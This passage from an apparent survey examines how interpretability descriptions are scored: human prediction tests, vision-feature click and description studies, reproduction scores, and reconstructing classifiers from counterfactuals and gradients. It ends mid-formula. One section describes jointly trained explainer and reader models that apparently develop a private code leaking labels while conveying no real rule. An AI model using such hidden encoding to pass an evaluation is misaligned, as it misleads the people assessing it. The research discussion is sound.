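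The limits of language should matter most when people judge inputs by eye or ear. A logistic regression model also has a slanted boundary, and its weights determine how much a change in one feature, such as age, offsets a change in another, such as income. But if people see those features as numbers, they can state the weights and do the arithmetic. They can't do this with the thickness and tilt of stripes unless they have a ruler and a protractor.

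An incomplete description can still be useful. Rosedahl and colleagues give the example of radiologists examining calcium deposits in a mammogram. Radiologists do better than chance if they follow an explicit rule to investigate further when there are five or more deposits in a cubic centimetre. Experts also judge whether the deposits look unusual or vary in shape and size, which is harder to put into words. Rosedahl and colleagues expect the rule to help novices improve quickly, but not to bring them close to an expert's accuracy.

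## Stating the rule and predicting the output in two studies of 2026

The experiments with striped discs suggest that people can sort by a boundary they can't put into words. If so, description and prediction tests should sometimes give different results about how well someone understands a model. Two studies from 2026 collected free-text descriptions and also ran a behavioural test, one with a simulated classifier and the other with parts of real vision networks.

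### Finding the peak that matters

Baer and colleagues showed 200 people a series of curves and asked whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. Each curve was a time series of 200 points, made by adding a feature to a random walk, a line that moves up or down by a random amount at each step. The feature covered 30 points in a row, at a random position. The true rule was

A if the feature is a peak, B if it is a valley.

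The random walk also had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily tell by eye which one mattered. A heatmap on each curve highlighted the stretch that supposedly determined the AI's decision. It showed the location but not the class, because the stretch could contain either a peak or a valley. The researchers simulated the AI's decisions with the true rule instead of training a model, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would be.

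The researchers made some explanations less correct by shifting the highlight sideways. In the 55% group, for example, only 55% of the highlighted area covered the feature, and the rest covered irrelevant points next to it. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, predicted the class of 20 more without feedback, and then wrote down what pattern they thought the AI used.

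Two coders sorted the descriptions into three categories. A description was correct if it named localised peaks or troughs, and incorrect if it named something else, such as the overall trend or the position of the highlight. The third category was for descriptions that reported no pattern or described only the heatmap. The coders initially agreed on 173 of the 200 descriptions, a kappa of 0.745, which is similar to the agreement estimated for the 2016 student experiment. They settled the rest by discussion.

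| Correctness of explanations | People | Mean prediction accuracy | Stated the correct rule | Stated something else | No pattern, or heatmap only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Reducing correctness from 100% to 70% clearly lowered accuracy, but the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55% correctness, and the researchers could rule out a fall of ten points or more.

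These averages combine people who worked out the task with people who didn't. With fully correct explanations, participants tended to score either very well or close to chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

### When a person's description and predictions disagree

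The researchers counted someone as an accurate predictor if they got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. In the group with fully correct explanations, the two tests gave these results:

| | At least 80% of predictions right | Fewer than 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the correct rule | 12 | 2 |
| Did not state it | 11 | 26 |

The tests agree for 38 of the 51 people (75%), a kappa of about 0.47. Most people who could state the rule could also predict from it. But of the 23 accurate predictors, nine described a different pattern and two reported none. These 11 are unlikely to have been guessing, because a guesser would get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time. If all 51 people had guessed, we would expect fewer than one to score that high.

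One explanation is that these people learned to associate the highlighted shape with a class but couldn't put this into words. Baer and colleagues caution that a decision rule is hard to state in a few sentences, especially for abstract and unfamiliar data such as time series, so they treat the descriptions as an exploratory addition to the prediction test. The students in the 2016 experiment could take their words from the printed rules.

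Another possibility is that some people used a different rule that also worked. Since a peak raises the curve, the rule "A if the highlighted part is high compared with the rest of the curve" would often give the right answer. A rough calculation from the published settings suggests it would be right about 85% of the time, if each step of the random walk has a standard deviation of 0.15. Someone who described this rule accurately might still have been marked incorrect, depending on how strictly the coders interpreted "peak".

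The researchers suggest interviewing accurate predictors, or asking them to think aloud, to find out what they had learned. Curves that get different labels under different rules could also help. For instance, a small peak in a low part of the curve is an A under the true rule but a B under the rule about height.

Some people also stated the correct rule and predicted poorly. This was true of two of the 14 people who stated it in the 100% group and nine of the 17 in the 85% group. (The difference between the groups is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.06.) There are several possible reasons:

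- Coders could accept a brief mention of "peaks", even if the person didn't know that peaks meant class A.
- The random walk partly hides some features, so even someone who applies the rule perfectly may make mistakes. A person who is right 80% of the time in the long run would score below 16 out of 20 on about 37% of tests.
- In the 85% group, the highlight included some irrelevant points, which could mislead someone who knew the rule.

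A description marked incorrect could also be an accurate account of a bad explanation. If the highlight partly covers an irrelevant upward slope, a participant might reasonably conclude that the AI looks for upward slopes. Unlike in the MUSE experiment, the coders compared descriptions with the AI's rule rather than with the explanation, so the scores reflect both participants' misreadings and flaws in the explanations.

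### How a feature acts as a classifier

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied features inside vision networks. These networks divide an image into small patches and represent each patch as a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few reusable components. Each component is a feature, and its activation measures how strongly it is present in a patch.

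A feature becomes a classifier once somebody chooses a threshold t:

yes if activation > t, otherwise no.

Its decision boundary is where the activation crosses t. If someone describes a feature as "animal eyes", they are in effect claiming that patches showing animal eyes are on the yes side and other patches are not. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) similarly treats the task of predicting when a unit is active as binary classification. One of the scores it covers is intersection over union, which is

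P(description applies and unit is active) / P(description applies or unit is active).

Suppose a feature is active on 10% of patches, the description "animal eyes" applies to 10%, and both are true of 6%. The description and the feature then agree on 92% of patches, with a kappa of about 0.56 and an intersection over union of 6/14, or 0.43. A description that applied to no patches would score 0 on both kappa and intersection over union.

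The autoencoders in this study have a built-in cut-off, because they keep only the 38 most active features for each patch and set the rest to zero. The researchers asked people where in a new image a feature would be strongest, or what it represented, but not where it stops being active.

### Clicking on a feature or describing it

The study compared six networks. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which developers train for reuse on many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers picked the three features that mattered most to each network's classification.

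Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, along with heatmaps showing where. They then either clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph, or wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers recruited about 440 people and analysed the answers of the 377 who passed their checks. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, reports 228 people in the clicking task, which would leave 149 for the writing task.

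Earlier researchers had usually asked participants to choose which of two images activated a unit. Colin and colleagues found that people can do this partly by elimination. When Colin and colleagues replaced the most useful example images with almost uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. Subtracting these baselines reversed the two networks' ranking in an earlier comparison.

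To score a click, the researchers compared it with a heatmap of the feature in the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than at the clicked point, and let m be the same share for the average heatmap value. Then

score = 0.5 × p/m if p < m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

With m = 0.7, a click at p = 0.91 scores 0.85. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but by this formula a random click scores 0.75 − m/2 on average, or 0.4 here, so the chance level varies somewhat between features. Someone who always clicked on the main object might also score above 0.5 without understanding the feature.

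The researchers scored the descriptions in two ways. For plausibility, they used CLIP, which converts both text and images into lists of numbers, or embeddings, and was trained to make matching pairs similar. They cropped each of the nine photographs around the point of strongest activation, then averaged the similarity between the description and the crops. Mismatched pairs averaged 0.19, and actual scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. For agreement, they used a separate text model called MPNet to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. (An earlier version of the paper by Colin and colleagues used only the CLIP score.)

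| Network | Click score (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B did better on both clicks and descriptions than all four foundation models, which are of similar size. ViT-S was barely ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 on clicks. Networks whose features were concentrated in small areas of an image scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for clicks and 0.99 for plausibility. This makes sense, since a small area gives people something definite to point at and name. Classification accuracy did not correlate significantly with any of the three interpretability scores, although six networks are too few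 to rule out a moderate correlation.

### Agreement between averages

Across the six networks, click scores correlated with plausibility at 0.84 and with agreement between people at 0.82. Colin and colleagues conclude that either task may be enough on its own in future work. The evidence is thin, because with only six networks the 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.98.

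The correlation also compares averages for whole networks, so it doesn't show whether the features people describe well are the ones they can locate. The paper gives examples of features that people could locate but not describe well, and of the reverse, but doesn't report how common either kind is. The correlation also can't show whether the same individuals are good at both tasks, because each person did only one.

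In the time-series study, the share of people who stated the correct rule correlates with mean prediction accuracy at about 0.87 across the four groups. Among individuals in the 100% group, however, stating the rule correlates with being an accurate predictor at only about 0.50. Group averages can therefore correlate strongly even when many people succeed at only one of the two tasks. Either task might be good enough to rank networks, but a good click score for a feature would be weak evidence that a particular person's description of it is correct.

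People's sense of understanding was less informative in both studies. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicks and agreement. In the time-series study, 40% of participants in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group said they understood how the AI worked, although they predicted little better than chance. Baer and colleagues found that such ratings correlated with prediction accuracy mainly when the explanations were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately.

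### Human coders and text similarity

Human coders can check the logic of a description, including whether it omits or reverses a condition, but they are slower than software, and their results depend on the categories they use. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied puzzles in which people and AI models work out a rule from examples of coloured grids, then apply it to a new grid. Coders marked each rule as correct and intended, correct but unintended, or incorrect. The "correct but unintended" category would have helped with the time-series descriptions.

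In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size and then by the numbers that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. The coders called this rule correct but unintended because it worked on all the examples, even though it gave the wrong answer on the new grid. A similar category would separate "high stretches are A" from a rule that doesn't predict the AI at all. We can't tell from the human data how often people state a good rule but fail to apply it, because the experimenters collected people's rules only for puzzles those people had solved.

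Coders also need to know the right answer. Baer and colleagues knew it because they wrote the rule, but nobody has a definitive description of a feature that a network learned. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP has its own biases and can't establish for certain whether a description captures the feature. They argue that using the same scorer for every network holds those biases constant, but that works only if the biases affect all the networks equally. If CLIP gives higher scores to object names than to descriptions of texture, for example, it will favour networks whose features resemble objects.

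Text similarity is easier to interpret when there is a reference answer. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) asked 58 people to label images generated to show what a network associates with a class, such as a breed of dog. A text model then compared each label with the hidden class name. The comparison can show whether people recognised the class, but a near miss, such as the wrong breed, might still score well. It also works only for parts of a network that already have names.

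CLIP's image-text scores can miss small words that change a description's meaning. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP models ignore the negation in a query when retrieving images, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) finds that CLIP's text embeddings for a sentence and its negation lie close together. The embeddings still retain some information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds that adding "not" shifts the embedding in a fairly consistent direction, and attributes the failure to how the similarity score uses the embedding.

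Word order causes a similar problem. According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), CLIP treats a caption as an unordered collection of concepts when comparing it with an image, so it is poor at distinguishing "an orange square and a blue triangle" from "an orange triangle and a blue square".

These weaknesses matter less for short names of visual features than for rules. "Animal eyes" contains no negation, but a description of a decision list could omit the list's negations and still score highly if words like "not" and "unless" don't affect the score.

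The plausibility score has a more basic limitation as a measure of boundary knowledge, because it uses only the nine photographs that activate a feature most. If a feature responds only to dogs' ears, "animal" fits all nine, and the score includes no photographs of other animals that would show that the description is too broad. Cropping the photographs helps a little. In the paper's example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 against the whole image, but the more specific phrase scored higher against the crops, at 0.29 compared with 0.261. Still, the crops come from where the feature is strongest, which is probably far from its boundary. Agreement between people doesn't solve this either, since everyone might write "animal".

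Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other image-text models. All six placed ViT-S and ViT-B at the top and SigLIP at the bottom, so the main ranking doesn't depend on one version of CLIP. But these models may share errors, and the researchers didn't compare the scores with human judgements. They could do so by showing judges a sample of the descriptions and images that activate each feature strongly, weakly and not at all.

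## Scoring a description by whether a reader can reproduce the predictions

Ratings, coding and similarity scores all rely on comparing a description with something else, such as a printed rule or a set of images. A more direct approach is to give the description to someone who has never seen the model and count how many of the model's outputs they can reproduce. This avoids having to decide how complete a description must be to count as correct.

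### The test and its controls

The test has four steps:

1. A describer, who may be a person or a language model, studies the classifier by reading its rules or by looking at its outputs for some inputs.
2. The describer writes a text about how the classifier labels inputs in general.
3. The experimenter draws new inputs from a stated distribution, and a reader who has never seen the classifier labels them from the text alone.
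4. The reproduction score is the reader's fidelity to the classifier on these inputs.

The describer must finish the text before seeing the new inputs, or the text could simply list the answers.

A high score may come from the reader's own assumptions rather than from the description. For example, the loan classifier outputs yes when income x is above 0.5 and savings y are above 0.4. A reader who hasn't seen the description might assume that banks approve people with more money, and answer yes when x + y > 1. If applicants are spread evenly over the unit square, that guess matches the classifier for 79% of them.

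| What the reader goes by | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No text, only the guess that x + y > 1 | 79% | 0.58 |
| "Income is above a half" | 80% | 0.60 |
| "Income and savings are both above a half" | 95% | 0.88 |
| A wrong text, "savings are below a half" | 30% | −0.40 |

The partial description in the second row adds one percentage point over this reader's guess, though it looked useful when compared with a copy that always predicts no.

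Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, build the no-text control into their definition of interpretability. They call a procedure for passing on information δ-interpretable if

error afterwards ≤ δ × error beforehand,

so a lower δ is better. If error means disagreement with the classifier, "both above a half" cuts it from 21% to 5%, a δ of 0.24. "Income is above a half" achieves only 0.95. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the procedure to a teacher whom a parent judges by testing the child before and after a lesson. If δ is above 1, the lesson did harm.

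Giving readers a wrong description, such as one written about a different classifier, tests whether they use the description at all. Readers who follow it should usually do worse than readers with no description. If readers do as well with the wrong description as with the right one, their score comes from something other than what the description says.

The experimenter should also score inputs near the boundary separately. Someone who reads "both above a half" is wrong only about applicants with incomes above 0.5 and savings between 0.4 and 0.5. They make up 5% of all applicants, but half of the high-income applicants whose savings are within 0.1 of the true cut-off.

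### Interpretability as a share of uncertainty removed

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interpretability by generalized distillation in Supervised Classification*, give a formal version in which both parties are models. Model A queries a black box B and trains on its outputs until it can learn nothing more about B's boundary. They define the interpretability of B to A as

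(uncertainty about B's boundary before − uncertainty after) / uncertainty before,

which runs from 0 to 1.

Measuring the uncertainty is the difficult part. They define a model's entropy as the number of ways to assign labels to the regions it divides the inputs into, which is at most c^C for c classes and C regions. The uncertainty before A interprets B is B's entropy, and the uncertainty afterwards is B's entropy minus A's, or zero if A's is larger. With two classes, a model with 9 regions would score 2⁹/2¹⁰ = 0.5 when interpreting a model with 10, and a model with 5 regions would score only 0.03. Information theorists normally take the logarithm of such counts, which would give scores of 0.9 and 0.5.

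The definition also doesn't account for the shape of the regions. The formula doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.9 means A can match 90% of B's boundary, which is how Agarwal and colleagues interpret such a score.

For finite data they first consider the share p of inputs on which A and B agree, and measure uncertainty as

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is the same for p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. A model whose agreement improved from 10% (chance with ten equally common classes) to 90% would therefore score zero. The formula they adopt instead uses differences between A's probabilities. As printed, it gives an uncertainty that rises as A's predictions approach B's and becomes infinite when they match, so it probably contains a mistake.

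The idea works better with the standard definition of uncertainty. The loan classifier approves 30% of applicants, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about each label. A reader who follows the rule "income is above a half" is always right when predicting a rejection and right 60% of the time when predicting an approval. On average 0.49 bits remain, so the reader's predictions remove 45% of the uncertainty, whereas always predicting rejection would remove none.

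Unlike fidelity, this measure gives a perfect score to a reader who gets every label backwards, because the answers still locate the boundary exactly, so it is best to report both. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (Cope and McBurney, 2021) similarly scores an explanation by the change in the recipient's understanding, but its formula relies on the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which no general method can compute.

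### Messages that leak the label

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, score explanations of single predictions. A classifier C labels an input x, an explainer E sees both and sends a message, and a reader L guesses the label from the message. The communication success rate is the share of inputs for which

L(E(x, C(x))) = C(x).

In the experiments, the classifiers are neural networks that label texts, and each message consists of unordered words from the text. The machine reader is a simple linear model.

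Because the explainer writes a new message for each input after seeing the label, the message can give the label away. Suppose the explainer sends "the" whenever the classifier says positive and "of" whenever it says negative. A reader who knows the code would have a success rate of 100% but learn nothing about how the classifier decides.

An explainer and a reader trained together could discover such a code by themselves. When Treviso and Martins trained the two jointly, they banned very common words and hid some of the classifier's labels from the explainer, which saw only 20% of them by the end of training. They also rewarded the explainer for predicting the classifier's internal state.

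They then tested the messages on people. Two annotators guessed the labels of 200 film reviews (positive or negative) and 200 sentence pairs (how the first sentence relates to the second, for example whether it supports or contradicts it). For the pairs, the annotators saw the whole second sentence but only selected words from the first. The table shows success rates for four explainers of the same type of network.

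| How the explainer chose words | Reviews, people | Reviews, machine | Sentence pairs, people | Sentence pairs, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly taking the most attended word and erasing it | 89.25% | 94.0% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| Sensitivity of the output to each word | 73.5% | 84.5% | 65.75% | 72.5% |
| The network's attention weights | 89.25% | 93.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Joint training with the machine reader | 96.75% | 98.5% | 58.0% | 93.5% |

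On film reviews, the jointly trained explainer did best with both machine and human readers, using fewer than three words per review. On sentence pairs, it did best with the machine but worst with people. Joint training had probably produced a code between the explainer and the machine despite the precautions, or at least a reliance on clues that mean little to a person. Treviso and Martins conclude only that this task needs more sophisticated explainers.

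Their baselines show that a reader can often match the classifier without a useful description. On the sentence pairs, the machine reader matched it about 74% of the time with no message, because the second sentence alone gives strong clues. On a dataset of news articles, the success rate was 92.4% when the message was random words and 97.6% with the best explainer.

A description of the whole classifier can't leak labels in this way if the describer finishes it before the experimenter draws the test inputs. Although one word can reveal a single label, a short text can convey thousands of labels for unseen inputs only if it contains information about the rule.

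### Teaching a concept to another person

Few experiments have tested whether people can pass on a learned boundary in words. In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019) recruited 224 people on Mechanical Turk and paired each "teacher" with a "student". They excluded 11 pairs, which would leave 101 pairs.

In each of five rounds, the teacher clicked on 50 pictures of creatures to find out which belonged to an invented species. Membership depended on a single yes-or-no feature or on several combined using "and" and "or". One of the 50 species was bugs without wings, and another was flowers with purple petals or thorns. The teacher then explained the species to the student in an online chat, which lasted until the student chose to move on. Finally, both labelled the same 50 new creatures without being able to look back at the chat. Each person's bonus depended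 on both scores.

Students were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 8.2. They also spent about 57 seconds less per concept, although the teachers' time included clicking on all 50 pictures.

The students matched their teachers' answers less closely than this small gap suggests. On average, they disagreed with their own teacher on 11.1 of the 50 creatures, so their fidelity to the teacher was 78%. Because there were only two possible answers, one of the two people was right whenever they disagreed. Given the 5.3-point gap, the teacher alone was right on about 14% of creatures and the student alone on about 8%. Some of that 8% probably came from slips by the teachers, since Chopra and colleagues found a few who explained a concept properly and then scored badly on the test.

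The researchers also compared students with teachers they had never talked to, which serves as a rough wrong-text control:

| Whose answers the student's were compared with | Different answers out of 50 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Their own teacher | 11.1 | 78% |
| A random teacher of the same concept | 13.5 | 73% |
| A random teacher of any concept | 19.9 | 60% |

If 60% agreement is expected by chance, 78% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44. The five-point difference between the first two rows indicates that students learned their own teacher's version of the concept, including its mistakes. Fidelity to the teacher and fidelity to the true rule are therefore different scores. Fidelity to the true rule matters if the aim is to copy the classifier, and it reflects both what the teacher failed to learn and what the teacher failed to convey.

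No students took the test without a chat, so the researchers used as a baseline the accuracy of someone who guesses yes as often as yes is correct. This baseline is lenient when a species is rare. If 20% of the creatures belong to the species, such a guesser is right 68% of the time, but someone who always answers no is right 80% of the time.

The setting favoured language in two ways. First, students could ask questions, which a written description can't answer, and the chats contained more follow-up messages (1,751) than unprompted explanations by teachers (1,012). Second, most of the features had obvious names. Where students did much worse than teachers, a few teachers had usually missed the obvious word. One described the wingless bugs as resembling a worm with a straightened body. With the striped discs, by contrast, even the researchers' own sentence about the diagonal boundary didn't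 help.

### Describing how two classifiers differ

Language models can both write the description and predict the classifier's outputs from it. *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) used them to describe how two classifiers with similar accuracy differ, to help people choose between them. The researchers trained pairs of classifiers on data about blood donors, diabetes patients and cars. The accuracies in each pair differed by at most 5 percentage points, but the two classifiers gave different labels to 15% to 30% of inputs.

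The describer saw a sample of inputs with both classifiers' outputs and used numerical ranges to describe where their decision boundaries differed. It was not allowed to quote individual cases. The reader, Llama 3.3 70B, then received this description, new inputs and one classifier's outputs, and had to predict the other classifier's outputs.

The table covers pairs that disagreed on 20% to 25% of inputs. Each range shows the lowest and highest average among four describers: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

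| Classifiers | Data | Reader's accuracy on all inputs | Accuracy where the two classifiers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Blood donors | 73–80% | 64–72% |
| Logistic regression | Diabetes | 71–81% | 55–61% |
| Logistic regression | Cars | 69–75% | 49–56% |
| Decision trees | Blood donors | 77–83% | 55–70% |
| Decision trees | Diabetes | 75–82% | 50–56% |
| Decision trees | Cars | 67–74% | 52–58% |
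| Neural networks | Blood donors | 80–82% | 62–66% |
| Neural networks | Diabetes | 73–82% | 53–58% |
| Neural networks | Cars | 60–68% | 47–58% |

Doda and colleagues emphasise overall accuracies of up to 80% and compare the results with random guessing. But a reader who ignored the text and copied the visible classifier's outputs would score 75% to 80%. On cars, no describer enabled the reader to beat that. The clearest exception is the decision trees for diabetes, where the reported accuracies imply that the pairs disagreed on about a third of the test inputs, so copying would score only about 68%.

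Accuracy on inputs where the two classifiers disagree is more informative, because copying scores zero there. With two labels, the reader has to reverse the label it sees to be right on these inputs. If it reversed labels at random, its accuracy on these inputs and its accuracy on the rest would add up to 100%. For blood donors and diabetes, the two figures add up to between 133% and 156%, so the reader had some idea of where the classifiers differed.

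A reader could have formed that idea without the text. If the visible classifier classifies a patient with very high glucose as healthy, a reader who knows about diabetes might guess that the other classifier predicts otherwise. Testing a reader without the text would show how often such guesses are right, but Doda and colleagues report no such control. The test sets also had only about 75 inputs each, so the figures for disagreements rest on 15 to 19 inputs per pair.

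When the researchers also showed the describer a printout of the decision trees, the reader's accuracy on the diabetes disagreements rose from 50–56% to 74–82%, and overall accuracy rose to about 90%. This is the strongest evidence that the text matters, because the reader's knowledge of diabetes was the same in both conditions and only better descriptions can explain the improvement.

Adding the weights of logistic regression models or neural networks made much less difference. The researchers suggest that logistic regression boundaries are already simple and that neural networks are too opaque for the weights to help much. The instructions may also have contributed, because they called for ranges of feature values, which suit the cut-offs in a decision tree better than the slanted boundary of a logistic regression model.

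### Checking words against code

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested describers on more than 2,000 functions whose true form the researchers knew. Some of the functions do arithmetic or alter strings of letters. Others score how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport, or look up facts, such as a country's capital. A language model could run a function on inputs of its choice before describing it.

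For numbers and strings, the describer also had to write code that imitates the function. Running this code gives a reproduction score directly, because no reader has to interpret it. For texts, a second language model read the description and chose which of three input-output pairs came from the function. The other two came from different functions.

On string functions, GPT-4 scored 23% for its code and 82% for its text. Correcting for the 33% expected from guessing lowers the text score to about 73%, still far above the code score. Schwettmann and colleagues explain that vague or slightly wrong descriptions are more likely to pass the text test. For example, one function changes the last letter of a word to the next letter of the alphabet and then reverses the word, so "apple" becomes "flppa". A reader told only that the function "reverses the word" would expect "elppa" and fail an exact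 test, but could easily pick "flppa" over the output of a function that capitalises words.

A description can score well overall even if it puts the boundary in the wrong place, as one of GPT-4's numeric descriptions does. The function it describes falls steeply from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4 ran the function on every whole number from −50 to 50, but wrote that the fall lies between −6 and 0. Its code still passes the benchmark's test, which allows a squared error of up to 0.1 relative to the function's average squared value. The code's error comes to about 0.04.

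Suppose we turn the function into a classifier that outputs yes when the value is above 5.2, the halfway point. GPT-4's code then matches the classifier on 97% of the range from −128 to 128, but on only half of the inputs within 5 units of the boundary.

Exceptions raise a similar problem. One kind of function returns a country's capital unless the country is in a certain region. Only two of the ten test questions for such a function are about countries in that region, so a description that omits the exception can still score 80%.

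Describers also failed because they chose uninformative inputs. GPT-4 scored 56% on hidden concepts when it chose all the words itself, and 89% when it started from a list that included two relevant words. Without such a list, the language models tended to try common words such as "apple" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds to spiders. A low reproduction score can therefore mean that the describer tested the model badly, not that the model is hard to describe.

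The describers in these two papers date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do much better. The scoring problems would remain, though, because a vague description can still pass a lenient test.

### Whether a language model can replace the human reader

Researchers can test a description without a reader by running the classifier on sentences generated from it. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes each label of a text classifier through representative sentences and a method for generating variations on them. On average, the classifier gave about 92% of the resulting sentences the intended label. But this doesn't show whether a person could use the description to label new inputs. For example, a spam filter might block every sentence in a set about lottery prizes, but someone reading the set wouldn't learn that the filter also blocks fake invoices. *Label Forensics*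 reduces this risk by rewarding varied sentences, but they may still not cover everything the classifier gives that label.

If the test does need a reader, a language model is quicker and cheaper than a person, and there is some evidence that it can give similar results. In the text test of Schwettmann and colleagues, the choices of a specially trained reader correlated highly with those of people doing the same task. This may not generalise, however. In Treviso and Martins's test with sentence pairs, the explainer that the machine reader ranked first was the one people found least helpful. Their reader was a small model trained for the task, so it could have learned a private code, which a general language model would have had no chance to do. But they deliberately chose a simple reader, because a more powerful one might succeed even with bad explanations.

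A powerful reader can draw on knowledge that the description doesn't contain. This is sometimes harmless, because people also use such knowledge, and it allows descriptions to be short. For example, a reader given "Returns the capital city" must know some geography to answer "Berlin" for Germany. The score is misleading if the reader knows much more geography than the people who will use the description.

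Readers' prior knowledge is a bigger problem, because they may use it instead of the text. A reader who knows how glucose relates to diabetes may score well at labeling patients even if the description is useless. The no-text control measures this effect if it uses the same reader and inputs. Experimenters can also give the features meaningless names, as Yuan and colleagues did. Reversing a rule in the text and seeing whether the reader's answers reverse too is another check.

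A language model may also follow texts that few people could use. For example, a text that lists all 113 numbers in the logistic regression model for mushrooms contains enough to copy the model exactly. A language model that can run code could apply it to thousands of inputs, but a person would have to do a long sum for each one. The language model's score therefore shows that the text contains the needed information, but testing human readers is necessary to find out whether people can use it.

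Machine readers can also use texts that would confuse people. Doda and colleagues rescaled their data before giving it to the describers, and one of the texts refers to blood donors with a "Recency" below about −70 months. The machine reader was given the same rescaled numbers, so it could apply the rule. A person who knew that recency meant months since the last donation would probably think the text was wrong.

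A reasonable compromise is to have a language model read every description and people read a sample, using the same inputs, and then check whether both rank the descriptions in the same order. This check should be repeated for each kind of task, because human and machine readers largely agreed about explanations of film reviews but not about explanations of sentence pairs.

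## Rebuilding a classifier from gradients and counterfactuals

Algorithms can copy a classifier using only its responses to queries, without any description of it. These copies are a baseline for judging human descriptions. If an easily made copy matches the model better than a reader with a description can, the description has to offer something else, such as understanding.

Someone trying to copy a classifier learns little from each query that returns only a label, but some systems also return explanations. Two common kinds are gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes, and counterfactuals, such as the smallest rise in income that would get a refused applicant a loan.

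### How one counterfactual can fix a flat boundary

Suppose a bank approves applicants when 3x + 4y > 4, where x is income and y is savings, both between 0 and 1. It refuses an applicant at (0.2, 0.1) and reports that the closest point at which the answer changes is (0.56, 0.58). The applicant would have to move by (0.36, 0.48). The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the boundary must be perpendicular to this move and pass through (0.56, 0.58):

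0.36(x − 0.56) + 0.48(y − 0.58) = 0.

Dividing by 0.12 and rearranging gives 3x + 4y = 4, which is the bank's exact boundary. In general, if x′ is the closest counterfactual to x, a flat boundary consists of all points z for which

(x′ − x)·(z − x′) = 0.

One counterfactual is enough however many features there are, whereas solving for the weights from probabilities takes another query for each added feature.

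Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) point out in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* that a system may offer counterfactuals only to people it refuses. A copier who picks inputs at random then needs at least one refusal to get a counterfactual. The probability of getting a refusal within n queries is 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ, where v is the share of inputs the model refuses. The bank in the example refuses 62.5% of evenly spread applicants, so five queries produce at least one refusal 99% of the time.

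The calculation works only if the counterfactual is the closest one in straight-line distance. If the bank instead minimised the sum of the changes to income and savings, it would tell the same applicant to raise savings to 0.85 and leave income alone. A copier who assumed that the line from the applicant to the counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle would conclude that the rule is "savings above 0.85", which matches the bank's decisions on 74.5% of evenly spread applicants, a kappa of only 0.38.

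Limits on the features cause a similar problem. For an applicant with an income of 1 and no savings, the shortest path to the line would require an income of 1.12, which is not allowed. The closest allowed counterfactual is (1, 0.25), and the path to it is not perpendicular to the boundary. This affects about 4% of the applicants the bank refuses. Dissanayake and Dutta do not account for such cases when they state that one query is certain to reconstruct a linear model if counterfactuals are available on both sides.

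### Finding hidden units from jumps in the gradient

A neural network's boundary is rarely flat, but a ReLU network consists of flat pieces. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed how to recover a network with one layer of h hidden units by querying its gradient. Its output is

f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + wₕ max(Aₕ·x, 0),

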